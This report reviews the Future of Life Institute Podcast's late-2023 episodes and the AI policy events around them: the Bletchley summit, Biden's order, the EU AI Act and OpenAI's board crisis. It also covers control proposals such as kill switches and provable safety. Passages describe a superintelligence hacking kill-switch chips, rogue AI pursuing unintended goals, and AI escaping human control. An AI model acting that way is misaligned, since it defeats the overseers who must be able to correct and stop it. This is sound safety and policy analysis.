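# The Future of Life Institute Podcast, October to December 2023

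## What did the podcast release, and which events of the quarter did it cover?

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is an interview programme about risks from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. FLI makes grants, runs educational campaigns and lobbies at the United Nations, in the US government and in the EU institutions, so it had a stake in several of the policy debates its podcast discussed.

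The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference on AI safety in 2015 that Mark Brakel, its director of policy, described as "arguably the first" in *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit*, one of the episodes below. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI models more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to FLI's December newsletter, *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023).

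The podcast's regular host is Gus Docker, who studied philosophy and computer science in Copenhagen. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Gus Docker*, he is active in the Danish branch of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. FLI also makes limited series. The one running in autumn 2023 was "Imagine A World", whose host, Guillaume Riesen, talked to prize-winners from an FLI contest for plausible and positive futures with advanced AI.

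The podcast released nine episodes between October and December 2023: six of Docker's interviews and the last three episodes of "Imagine A World". Two recurring terms are artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do, and superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly all of that work. The dates and lengths here come from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast feed. The feed dates the Omohundro episode 5 October, but FLI's web page for it, *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023), gives 6 October.

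| Released | Guest | Length | Subject | Events since the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Chi Rainer Bornfree ("Imagine A World") | 1 h 4 min | A fictional future in which AI lets people talk with animals | |
| 5 October | Steve Omohundro, computer scientist and physicist | 2 h 2 min | AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety | |
| 10 October | Michael Vassar ("Imagine A World") | 50 min | A fictional future in which AI splits society into separate realities | |
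| 17 October | Mark L ("Imagine A World") | 59 min | A fictional future with AI advisers | |
| 20 October | Samuel Hammond, economist at the Foundation for American Innovation | 2 h 14 min | AGI's effect on governments and the economy | |
| 3 November | Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety and Elon Musk's company xAI | 2 h 7 min | Catastrophic risks from AI | Biden's executive order (30 October); Bletchley summit (1–2 November) |
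| 17 November | Mark Brakel, FLI | 1 h 48 min | The Bletchley summit and AI policy | OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman (17 November) |
| 1 December | Darren McKee, author of *Uncontrollable* | 1 h 40 min | Whether people could control a superintelligence | Altman returns (21 November) |
| 14 December | Frank Sauer, head of research at the Metis Institute | 1 h 42 min | Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action | Provisional deal on the EU AI Act (8 December) |

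Docker's interviews came out every two weeks, give or take a day, regardless of the news. Of the events in the last column, the show notes (each episode's published description and chapter list) name only the summit, in the Brakel episode. That episode has one chapter on the summit and another on the EU AI Act, which negotiators had yet to settle. Its notes list "AI regulation in the EU and US" but don't name Biden's order, which CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University, dates to 30 October. Docker brought up the order about 22 minutes into the conversation.

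### The gap between recording and release

An episode's release date is a poor guide to what its guest could have known. Brakel, FLI's policy director, said at the start of his episode that they were recording "on the morning of day two of the summit", which was 2 November. FLI released the episode on 17 November, the day OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, so Brakel could not have discussed the dismissal.

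The gap between recording and release was much longer for Sauer's interview. Near the end of the Brakel recording, Docker recalled an earlier conversation in which Sauer gave examples of painted patterns that make a drone misread a car. This was almost certainly the interview FLI released, because the Sauer episode has a chapter called "Tricking autonomous systems". It therefore took place before 2 November, at least six weeks before FLI released it. Sauer could not have discussed the OpenAI crisis or the EU deal, although the episode came out after both.

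### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. It later restructured to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board kept control, and its independent members held no equity in the company. On 17 November 2023 the board announced that Sam Altman would leave the board and his job as chief executive. The remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of CSET. The board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). The announcement contains no example of this and no complaint about a particular model or product.

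Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as board chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit the same afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*.

According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Murati held the post for two days and pressed for the return of Altman and Brockman. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, replaced her on 19 November and threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Employees protested, and Sutskever, who had helped organise Altman's removal, signed a letter supporting his reinstatement. Shear's tenure ended when Altman returned on 21 November. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* puts the return four days after the removal, while Bloomberg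 Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* puts it at five. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

Much fuller accounts of the directors' reasons came in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, an early funder, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a nonprofit into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. The board's quarrel with Altman was a side issue, but most of the people involved had to testify about it.

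Toner testified that the directors had no single cause in mind. Fortune (2026) quotes Toner on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to the board's oversight. The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* reports Toner's account that the matter started when Sutskever came forward with concerns. Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The memo was 52 pages long, and Sutskever had spent a year collecting the material, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Sutskever also testified that Altman's conduct did not help the goal of creating safe AGI, and said that he later changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

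Sutskever and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", which seems inconsistent with Murati's efforts to bring Altman back. In recorded testimony, Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). In the allegation most closely related to safety, Murati testified that Altman had claimed OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati answered no when asked whether Altman was telling the truth.

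Altman disputed the charge of dishonesty, testifying that he "was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors had handled his removal.

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, a claim that Tabios (2026) puts at $150 billion in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). Those claims were about OpenAI's shift toward profit, so I would not read the result as a finding on whether Altman was candid with the board in 2023. On that question, Toner, Sutskever and Murati gave sworn testimony against Altman, who denied the accusation under oath.

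### The podcast's silence on OpenAI

No show notes from the quarter mention Altman or OpenAI's board. Docker recorded eight of the nine episodes before the board removed Altman on 17 November. Six of these were already out, and Docker had recorded the other two, with Brakel and Sauer, by 2 November. The ninth, with McKee, appeared two weeks after the removal. If the gap between recording and release was the same as for Brakel's episode, Docker recorded it on 16 November, but this is a guess from a single known interval, and the real date could be later. The episode's page, the Future of Life Institute's *Darren McKee on Uncontrollable Superintelligence* (2023), lists nine chapters, on subjects such as self-preservation in AI systems and "Concrete AI safety proposals". None is about OpenAI. The page has no transcript, so McKee or Docker could still have mentioned OpenAI in passing.

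The podcast's first guest of 2024, on 6 January, was Carl Robichaud, who discussed preventing nuclear war. The descriptions of later episodes that year do not name the board crisis either.

Recording delays cannot explain why FLI's newsletter, which goes out at the end of each month, left out the crisis at OpenAI. The November issue, *Save the EU AI Act*, lists the Brakel episode, so FLI finished it on or after the day of Altman's removal, but it doesn't mention OpenAI or Altman. The December issue doesn't cover the crisis, and neither does the January one, *The Year of Fake* (2024), which leads with the Doomsday Clock and deepfakes. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, published a retrospective on the crisis in its own newsletter, so the subject was within the field's interests.

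The reason FLI passed over it is unclear. In November FLI was campaigning against a push by France, Germany and Italy to exempt the most powerful models from the EU AI Act, and the newsletter opens with that campaign. FLI is a small organisation and may have given its own campaign priority.

### The January special with Flo Crivello

The podcast first gave Biden's order its own chapter on 19 January 2024, in a 47-minute special, the Future of Life Institute's *Special* (2024). In it, Nathan Labenz, host of another podcast, interviewed Flo Crivello, founder of the AI start-up Lindy. This interview was also old when FLI released it. Labenz had released it on his own podcast about eleven weeks earlier, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy AI Founder Flo Crivello on Biden's Executive Order and AI Safety*, and in it he describes the order as "put out this week". The interview too predates the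 OpenAI crisis.

Crivello, a libertarian, had watched regulatory capture (established interests bending rules in their own favour) while working at Uber, and expected governments to get most AI regulation wrong. Crivello still wanted AI regulated because human extinction might be at stake. The order was a pleasant surprise to Crivello, who had feared rules written by people who did not understand the technology but found that it used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. As Labenz summarised it, a developer planning a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to tell the government and hand over its test results.

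Crivello saw a weakness in computation thresholds, since computation is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms or a change in training method can produce similar ability with less computation, so a dangerous model could fall below a fixed threshold. Labenz mentioned proposals for lowering the threshold over time, but thought these harder to win support for because people dislike regulating things that haven't been invented yet.

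Crivello thought that reports would never be enough and proposed a kill switch. Manufacturers would build a small receiver, much like a GPS chip, into every high-end AI processor, and a central authority could shut them all down at once with a broadcast signal. The plan relies on a narrow supply chain. A government can pressure the chip designer NVIDIA, the manufacturer TSMC or the equipment maker ASML more easily than the thousands of start-ups that build applications. Crivello knew of little research on how to build the switch, and conceded that a superintelligence might hack the chips or the satellites first.

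The urgency came from Crivello's forecast of a better than even chance of AGI in two to eight years, between late 2025 and late 2031. Crivello believed that GPT-4 already contained the most critical component and that the rest was engineering around the model. Crivello therefore thought companies should stop publishing the weights of such models, the numbers needed to run them, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Labenz was not persuaded about GPT-4 and pointed out that it still could not play tic-tac-toe.

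## What did the podcast say about the Bletchley summit, Biden's order and the EU AI Act?

Docker interviewed Mark Brakel, his colleague at an organisation that had lobbied on all three matters. Docker told listeners this at the start and asked Brakel a fair number of sceptical questions, but neither man seriously argued against regulation.

### The Bletchley summit

The British government brought ministers, AI companies and researchers to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Interviewed on the second morning, Brakel called the summit a milestone. Twenty-eight countries had released a statement acknowledging potentially catastrophic risks from AI. China had shared a stage with the United States, which Brakel doubted would have happened at a meeting in Beijing or Washington. The US commerce secretary had announced an AI safety institute, and South Korea had agreed to host another summit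 in six months and France one in a year.

In September 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, its *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), which listed Brakel as the contact. FLI wanted China to take part and a second summit to be held in May 2024, and got both. It also attached a draft declaration with much tougher commitments, under which governments would have required independent audits of dangerous models before release, monitored large concentrations of computing power, restricted the most capable open-source models and set up a working group to design a global agency.

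The text that governments agreed, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), contains none of those commitments. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular worries. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding and to write national policies, which could differ, but they only encouraged companies to be open about their safety plans. Brakel had described this fairly when he warned that the "pomp and ceremony" did not create "enforcement agencies or hard law" and left both to later summits.

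He was too hopeful about China. He said the Chinese delegation, at first invited only for day one, could now attend day two, which he thought more important because it was smaller and Sunak would chair it. But the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as backing that day's statement on testing new models, and China is not among them. Chinese officials may have attended other sessions.

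Five weeks earlier, McBride (2023), a lecturer in AI and government at Oxford, had argued in *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful* that a small group preoccupied with human extinction had set the agenda, and that the organisers had ignored existing forums such as the Global Partnership on AI. McBride also considered Britain a minor player, since American and Chinese companies build most of the large models, and expected rivalry between states to prevent any lasting international commitment.

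McBride was right about binding commitments. The summits continued, but safety was no longer central. South Korea hosted the second in May 2024, as planned. France hosted the third, called the "AI Action Summit", in February 2025, a few months late, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. Brakel had heard a rumour that Canada would host next, but India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026.

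The institutions lasted better than McBride's forecast suggested. The British government told Parliament that the summit's results included a new AI Safety Institute and an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both still test models. According to the consultancy EY, the American centre made voluntary agreements with several leading developers in May 2026 for access to their models before release.

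### Biden's executive order

President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 three days before the recording, and Brakel said FLI was still early in its analysis. He liked that the order covered discrimination in housing and hiring as well as the most dangerous models, and he hoped this would end the "endless ethics versus safety debate".

The compulsory part of Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), is short. In section 4.2, Biden told the commerce secretary to use the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models" would have to report to the government. These are large general models that could seriously help someone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, or that could evade human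 control. A developer had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and hand over the results of red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, fixed thresholds decided who had to report:

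| What the owner or developer has | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | Capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, with fast links between machines |

A cluster at the limit, running at its full theoretical speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

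Brakel complained that the order gave most of the enforcement to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), although "that agency can't enforce anything". He wondered whether part of the Department of Energy might do better. NIST does lack enforcement powers, but Biden hadn't given it that job. He had asked it for guidelines, including some on red teaming, within 270 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security, also part of the Commerce Department, had the power to compel reports. It sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 and that September proposed making them report every quarter, according to the Federal Register (2024). The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the lowest threshold for a general model was above "all or virtually all models in use".

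The complaint's larger point is still right, because these duties only required companies to provide information. The bureau could make a company describe a dangerous model, but section 4.2 gave it no power to stop the release.

Brakel also overstated the part on biology when he said the order "mandates more oversight" of companies that make DNA. Biden asked officials for a framework to encourage these companies to screen customers' orders. The pressure on the companies was indirect, since researchers with federal funding would have to buy from those that followed the framework.

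President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records, before the bureau had finalized its quarterly reports. A president can revoke an executive order at any time, and Brakel had said that the country also needed enforceable law from Congress. He thought Congress could pass such a law because AI policy had so far been "remarkably bipartisan".

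Three years later, Republicans and Democrats are cooperating on AI legislation, but it has not become law. In July 2026 the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), FLI and other groups asked Senate leaders that month for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, much what Brakel had wanted in 2023.

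By December Congress had three serious proposals on frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations and the government could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring approval before any release.

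For now the White House is acting without such a law. In Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, Trump asked developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. This is formally voluntary, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This is more direct pressure than section 4.2 of Biden's order allowed.

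### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. By the time of the interview, the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, were negotiating the final text in the trilogue. Brakel explained that the draft sorts uses of AI by risk and prohibits the riskiest outright, such as subliminal manipulation and social scoring. His example of social scoring was a city that takes ten points from anyone who crosses a red light and gives some back for looking after an elderly relative.

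The next category is high-risk uses, including hiring, critical infrastructure and biometric identification by the police. Companies may sell these systems but must show what data went into them, what risks they found and what they did about bias. Under the latest compromise, systems in these areas would count as high-risk only if their risks were particularly severe. Most other uses, such as navigation in Google Maps, are subject only to voluntary guidance, although AI-generated text, images and voices need a label.

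The EU AI Act's risk levels depend on how AI is used, which left a gap for models with no fixed use. Brakel gave the example of a hospital that builds a chatbot for patients on GPT-4. Under the first draft, the hospital would be responsible for everything the chatbot produced, even if it didn't understand the system it had bought. FLI wanted the developer of the general-purpose model to bear these duties, and Brakel believed the updated text required this.

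France had already proposed revising that text to exempt large language models and open source, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), which FLI last updated on 6 November. Later that month France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed replacing the planned duties for such models with codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Brakel had blamed the Act's delays mainly on lobbyists for big American companies, but in the final weeks the main resistance came from European governments, which had their own model developers to protect, such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

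The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 to 9 December, and FLI got most of what it wanted on the duties of model developers. Under the law that followed, developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training material. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when a model uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Developers of these models must test them adversarially, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

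The final law did less to meet Brakel's other requests. He wanted independent auditors to check models like GPT-4 against fixed criteria, and he disliked the word "evals" because a company can evaluate the wrong thing or choose a friendly evaluator. The law lets developers do the required evaluations themselves, although the Commission can appoint outside experts to examine a model. He also objected that a company in Slovakia could sell a system to Uganda without following any of the rules, and the final law still allows this.

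He had cited fines of 4% to 6% of annual turnover, which he thought were large enough to make the rules effective. The final Act sets a maximum of 7% for prohibited uses, but only 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers who break the rules on general-purpose models. Those rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose the fines on 2 August 2026.

### Voluntary scaling policies

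Some companies at Bletchley favoured a lighter approach, the responsible scaling policy, which is a company's own commitment to tie further AI development to safety tests and safeguards. Only Anthropic had published such a policy when the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, compared company safety policies for the summit.

Brakel thought that responsible scaling policies could help lawmakers define rules, but that the idea had done "a bit of a belly flop" in the week before the summit, when critics pointed out that calling scaling "responsible" does not make it safe. His main argument was that people at these companies may care about safety, but the companies must make a profit to survive, and a careful company loses ground to its competitors unless the law binds them all.

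To show what the policies left out, Brakel sent listeners to the comparison that FLI had published shortly before the summit. FLI marked 17 proposals against twelve criteria. These are some of its verdicts:

| Proposal | Registration of models | Outside audits | Developer must show safety | Liability for harm | Covers large language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | No | No | No | No | Yes |
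| Biden's order | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, compromise text | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, French revision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| FLI's own proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose the table's twelve criteria, and its own proposal met eleven of them, so the table is a better guide to what FLI wanted than a neutral ranking. It also counts features without measuring whether any government would adopt them. FLI's proposal has four levels, modelled on Anthropic's. For models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a government would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training. For those trained with at least 10<sup>27</sup>, or any model that might lead to AGI, an international agency would have to certify a formal proof that the model was controllable, aligned with human values and fitted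 with a kill switch. Until that agency existed, the UN Security Council would decide, and any of its five permanent members could veto. Developers had no such proofs for large language models, so the proposal would in effect have banned them at the top level.

FLI's proposal missed only one criterion, a limit on computing power. Brakel nevertheless spoke well of a hard cap for the top tier. He conceded that a cap would not last as hardware improved, but thought it could allow time to write laws. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023), a paper by FLI's executive director, argued for hard limits on both training and running models.

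Docker raised the pragmatists' defence that voluntary policies might be the most anyone could get. Brakel answered that in February he would have laughed at the idea of a government summit on AI safety, so this was a time for ambition. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models and originated the policies, had a better defence. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it too expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, but recommended them as a first step that companies could take themselves. On this view, the policies prepare the ground for regulation. FLI's proposal is an example, since it borrows Anthropic's definitions of dangerous capabilities.

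In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This is what Brakel's argument would lead us to expect, because a promise to stop alone is the hardest kind to keep while rivals carry on. Two months earlier, an index commissioned by FLI had given eight AI companies Ds and Fs for their plans to keep superintelligence safe, according to Fortune (2025). METR's defence still holds as an account of how to develop tests and definitions, but in the case where the voluntary policy was most explicit, it failed as a way of making a company stop.

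### Capture and timing

Docker asked whether the leading AI companies wanted regulation so they could shape it and keep out competitors. Brakel worried about this "somewhat", and compared AI to medicine. He said licensing stops your grandmother from selling her potion as a cure, which concentrates the market, but most people accept this because they want drugs that work.

The comparison addresses the fear that rules will be too strict for small companies, but not the possibility that they will be too weak for large ones. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might add legal obstacles to keeping a dangerous model off the market. That is one journalist's reading of a draft, but it concerns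 the company that had presented itself as the most committed to safety.

Brakel was frustrated with researchers who wanted to study AI for a few more years and call the government just before AI became dangerous, because democracies need time to deliberate, hire experts and build departments. He granted that a disaster might still happen before the law was in place, but didn't see that as a reason to stop working on the law.

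Docker then asked whether governments were rushing. Brakel replied that many of the benefits people want come from narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and doesn't need a giant general model. He also thought that loosening a strict law would be easier than strengthening a weak one, because a second AI bill gets no celebration and little press. Docker objected that regulations tend to outlive their usefulness. Brakel accepted that this might mean losing decades of benefits, but thought some delay was tolerable if the alternative was a substantial risk of extinction.

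The AI Act's history complicates Brakel's argument. The Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators later added the duties on general-purpose models that FLI valued. A quicker legislature would have passed a law without those duties and, by Brakel's reasoning, would then have struggled to add them.

### Open models and a "CERN for AI"

Brakel called open source possibly the hardest question in AI governance. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards. He wanted to ban the release of certain dangerous models, much as the United States bans its physicists from sharing bomb designs, but believed most models would face no restriction. He also recommended a paper by Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who suspected Meta had commercial motives for supporting openness.

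However, a company's motives do not determine whether openness is good for everyone else, and there was little evidence of danger. Brakel himself said it was still unclear whether current models made biological weapons easier to build. Biden's order recognised "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" in open weights and asked the Commerce Department to consult the public. The resulting report, published in July 2024, found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring.

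Docker raised a different concern, that closing off models could leave the world with two providers working closely with a government. Brakel admitted that "you can't exactly have it both ways". As a solution, he proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European laboratory for particle physics. Several governments would develop advanced AI together, under public oversight and not necessarily in one place, while a hard limit on computing power held private rivals back. He would start with the countries that expose the world to the most risk, because waiting for all 193 members of the United Nations would take too long. His proposal went further than FLI's paper for the summit, in which FLI had asked governments only to consider a similar institution for safety research.

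He would start with the United States and China, which have the strongest reasons to refuse. Before the summit, McBride had argued that global agreement is unlikely because states want AI for their own strategic advantage. Docker warned that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all began with safety in mind, partly in reaction to others who seemed careless, and that each new entrant may have sped up the race. Brakel answered that a joint project would have to come with binding limits on everyone else, so it depends on the kind of agreement McBride thought unlikely.

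## What did guests say about keeping advanced AI under control?

Among Docker's guests, Steve Omohundro wants machines that act only with a mathematical proof of safety, while Dan Hendrycks doubts that any one method will be enough and wants many imperfect defences. Darren McKee wrote a book to convince ordinary readers that a superintelligence could escape human control.

The Hendrycks episode has a full transcript, but the Future of Life Institute's pages for the other two episodes have only show notes. The account of Omohundro below therefore comes from a paper he published a month before his episode, and most of the account of McKee comes from an interview he gave to another podcast six days after his episode.

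### Omohundro's proofs

Omohundro trained as a physicist, taught computer science at the University of Illinois and later worked at Meta, according to London Futurists' *Provably safe AGI, with Steve Omohundro*. His co-author, Max Tegmark of MIT, is FLI's president, so this interview also covered the ideas of people close to FLI.

Companies mostly try to make models safe by training them on human preferences and then testing them. In *Provably Safe AGI*, Omohundro (2023) called such methods too "soft" to give "hard" guarantees. Tests can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. He has in mind a superintelligent opponent that would look for whatever the testers missed, but that even so could not prove a false theorem.

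Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, build their proposal on this fact:

1. People write a formal specification, an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. An easy one is that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials.
2. An AI writes a program to meet the specification, along with a proof that it does. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis.
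3. A small separate program checks the proof. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the checker.
4. Secure hardware runs this check before a device does anything, an arrangement the authors call a provable contract. A graphics chip would refuse to run code that had no proof. Further contracts would control how people change the rules, for example by a vote.
5. Sensors in the hardware detect tampering. A chip under attack would erase its cryptographic keys, and a laboratory machine might destroy the dangerous material inside it.

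As a result of the second step, the finished system would usually not be a neural network. The authors think language models are too messy for anyone to prove much about them. Networks would still discover how to do a task, because they are very good at learning. AI would then turn that knowledge into ordinary code, either by writing the program directly or through mechanistic interpretability, which means studying the inside of a trained network to see how it works.

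The plan also relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. In a formal proof, every line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. A computer can check the proof by reading through it once, so a proof twice as long takes about twice as long to check. The checker for Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, is only 300 lines of Python.

To find a proof, the computer has to search the possible strings of symbols, and their number grows exponentially with length. With only two symbols, there are 2<sup>100</sup> strings of length 100, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Splitting the problem into two proofs of length 50 reduces the search to 2<sup>50</sup> + 2<sup>50</sup> strings, about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, so the authors expected AI that could break problems into parts to do well. People wouldn't have to understand the resulting proof as long as they understood the specification and trusted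 the checker.

### A virus, and the trouble with specifications

In an example Tegmark and Omohundro take from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, terrorists use an AGI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make the DNA, spread the virus with drones and publicise the attack with social media bots.

Provable contracts could stop the terrorists at each stage. The design software would not produce a virus without a proof that it was safe for humans, and the chips would not run uncertified software. If the terrorists got hold of a design anyway, the DNA machine would not make it without a proof, and the drones would not take off without one. The bots would fail because they could not prove they were human.

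It is unclear what the DNA machine would check. If the specification is a list of known pathogens, a proof can establish that an order is not on the list, but this wouldn't help against a new virus. If the specification is that the DNA must be harmless to people, someone has to define harm in terms of molecules and human bodies, which biologists cannot do.

This is the main objection to the whole approach. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which predates the proposal, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's doubt that "provably safe" AGI is feasible. Goertzel pointed out that any proof about the real world rests on assumptions about physics, which physicists may revise, and suspected that a provable design would need an impossible amount of computation. Revisions to physics worry me less, since ordinary biology causes problems for the DNA machine.

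The show notes for Omohundro's episode include chapters called "Can we formalize safety?" and "Real-world provable safety", so he and Docker did discuss the problem. In the paper, Tegmark and Omohundro reply that work can start with things that are easy to specify, especially computer security, where better guarantees would already make AI safer. For the physical world, they suggest treating each device as approximately a computation and calculating how large the error could be. They list this among their unsolved challenges, so their approach to the physical world is still a research plan.

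They also argue that theirs is the only path to controllable AGI. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AGI may find that way. This is true when no proof exists, but a system may be safe even if nobody has found the proof yet. The argument is also about a formal model of the machine, and the real machine may differ from that model.

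Their forecast about AI and mathematics has held up much better. In 2023 they could cite a Meta system that proved 82.6% of the theorems in Metamath. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, one of the big open problems in optimisation, and the proof passed the checker Lean, as Sophie Huiberts (2026) describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*

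Software has advanced too. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI also had to write the code, it succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for writing verified code, but only 27% of the time in Lean. His team is now applying the method to the messaging app Signal.

All these successes are in areas where someone can write down exactly what needs proving, such as a conjecture. Nobody has stated "Don't harm humans" that precisely.

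### Hendrycks's four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and was also advising Musk's xAI. In *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he said Musk put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20 to 30%, and he expected xAI to be one of the three main AI companies within about two years. He later said racing between AI developers was the danger that concerned him most. Docker did not ask how he reconciled that concern with advising a new competitor.

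Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, in *Catastrophic Risks from AI*, sort the dangers into four categories. The defences in this table are ones that Hendrycks suggested to Docker:

| Source | What could happen | Some defences |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone uses AI to make a pandemic virus, or tells an AI agent to destroy humanity | Giving advanced biological abilities only to medical researchers; legal liability for cloud providers |
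| Racing | Developers cut corners and hand over more and more decisions because their rivals do | International agreements; antitrust rules that let companies cooperate on safety |
| Organisational failure | A company leaks a dangerous model or loses control of an experiment | Internal audits; a chief risk officer; better information security |
| Rogue AI | A system pursues a goal its developers did not intend | Detecting unusual behaviour; reading and changing the model's internal states |

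Ten years earlier, most discussion had been about rogue AI. Hendrycks thought that a few early thinkers had too much influence, and that people had wrongly dismissed malicious use as a distraction. He preferred to look for anything that makes a catastrophe more likely, even if it would not cause one directly. His example was a world war, in which governments would rush AI into use before anyone had made it reliable.

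Hendrycks thought that good intentions hardly matter in a race to build advanced AI. Even if everyone agreed that the technology had a 5% chance of ending humanity, a government that expected certain defeat without it might still go ahead, as governments did with nuclear weapons. So he thought it was not enough to persuade leaders that the risk was real. Their incentives also had to change.

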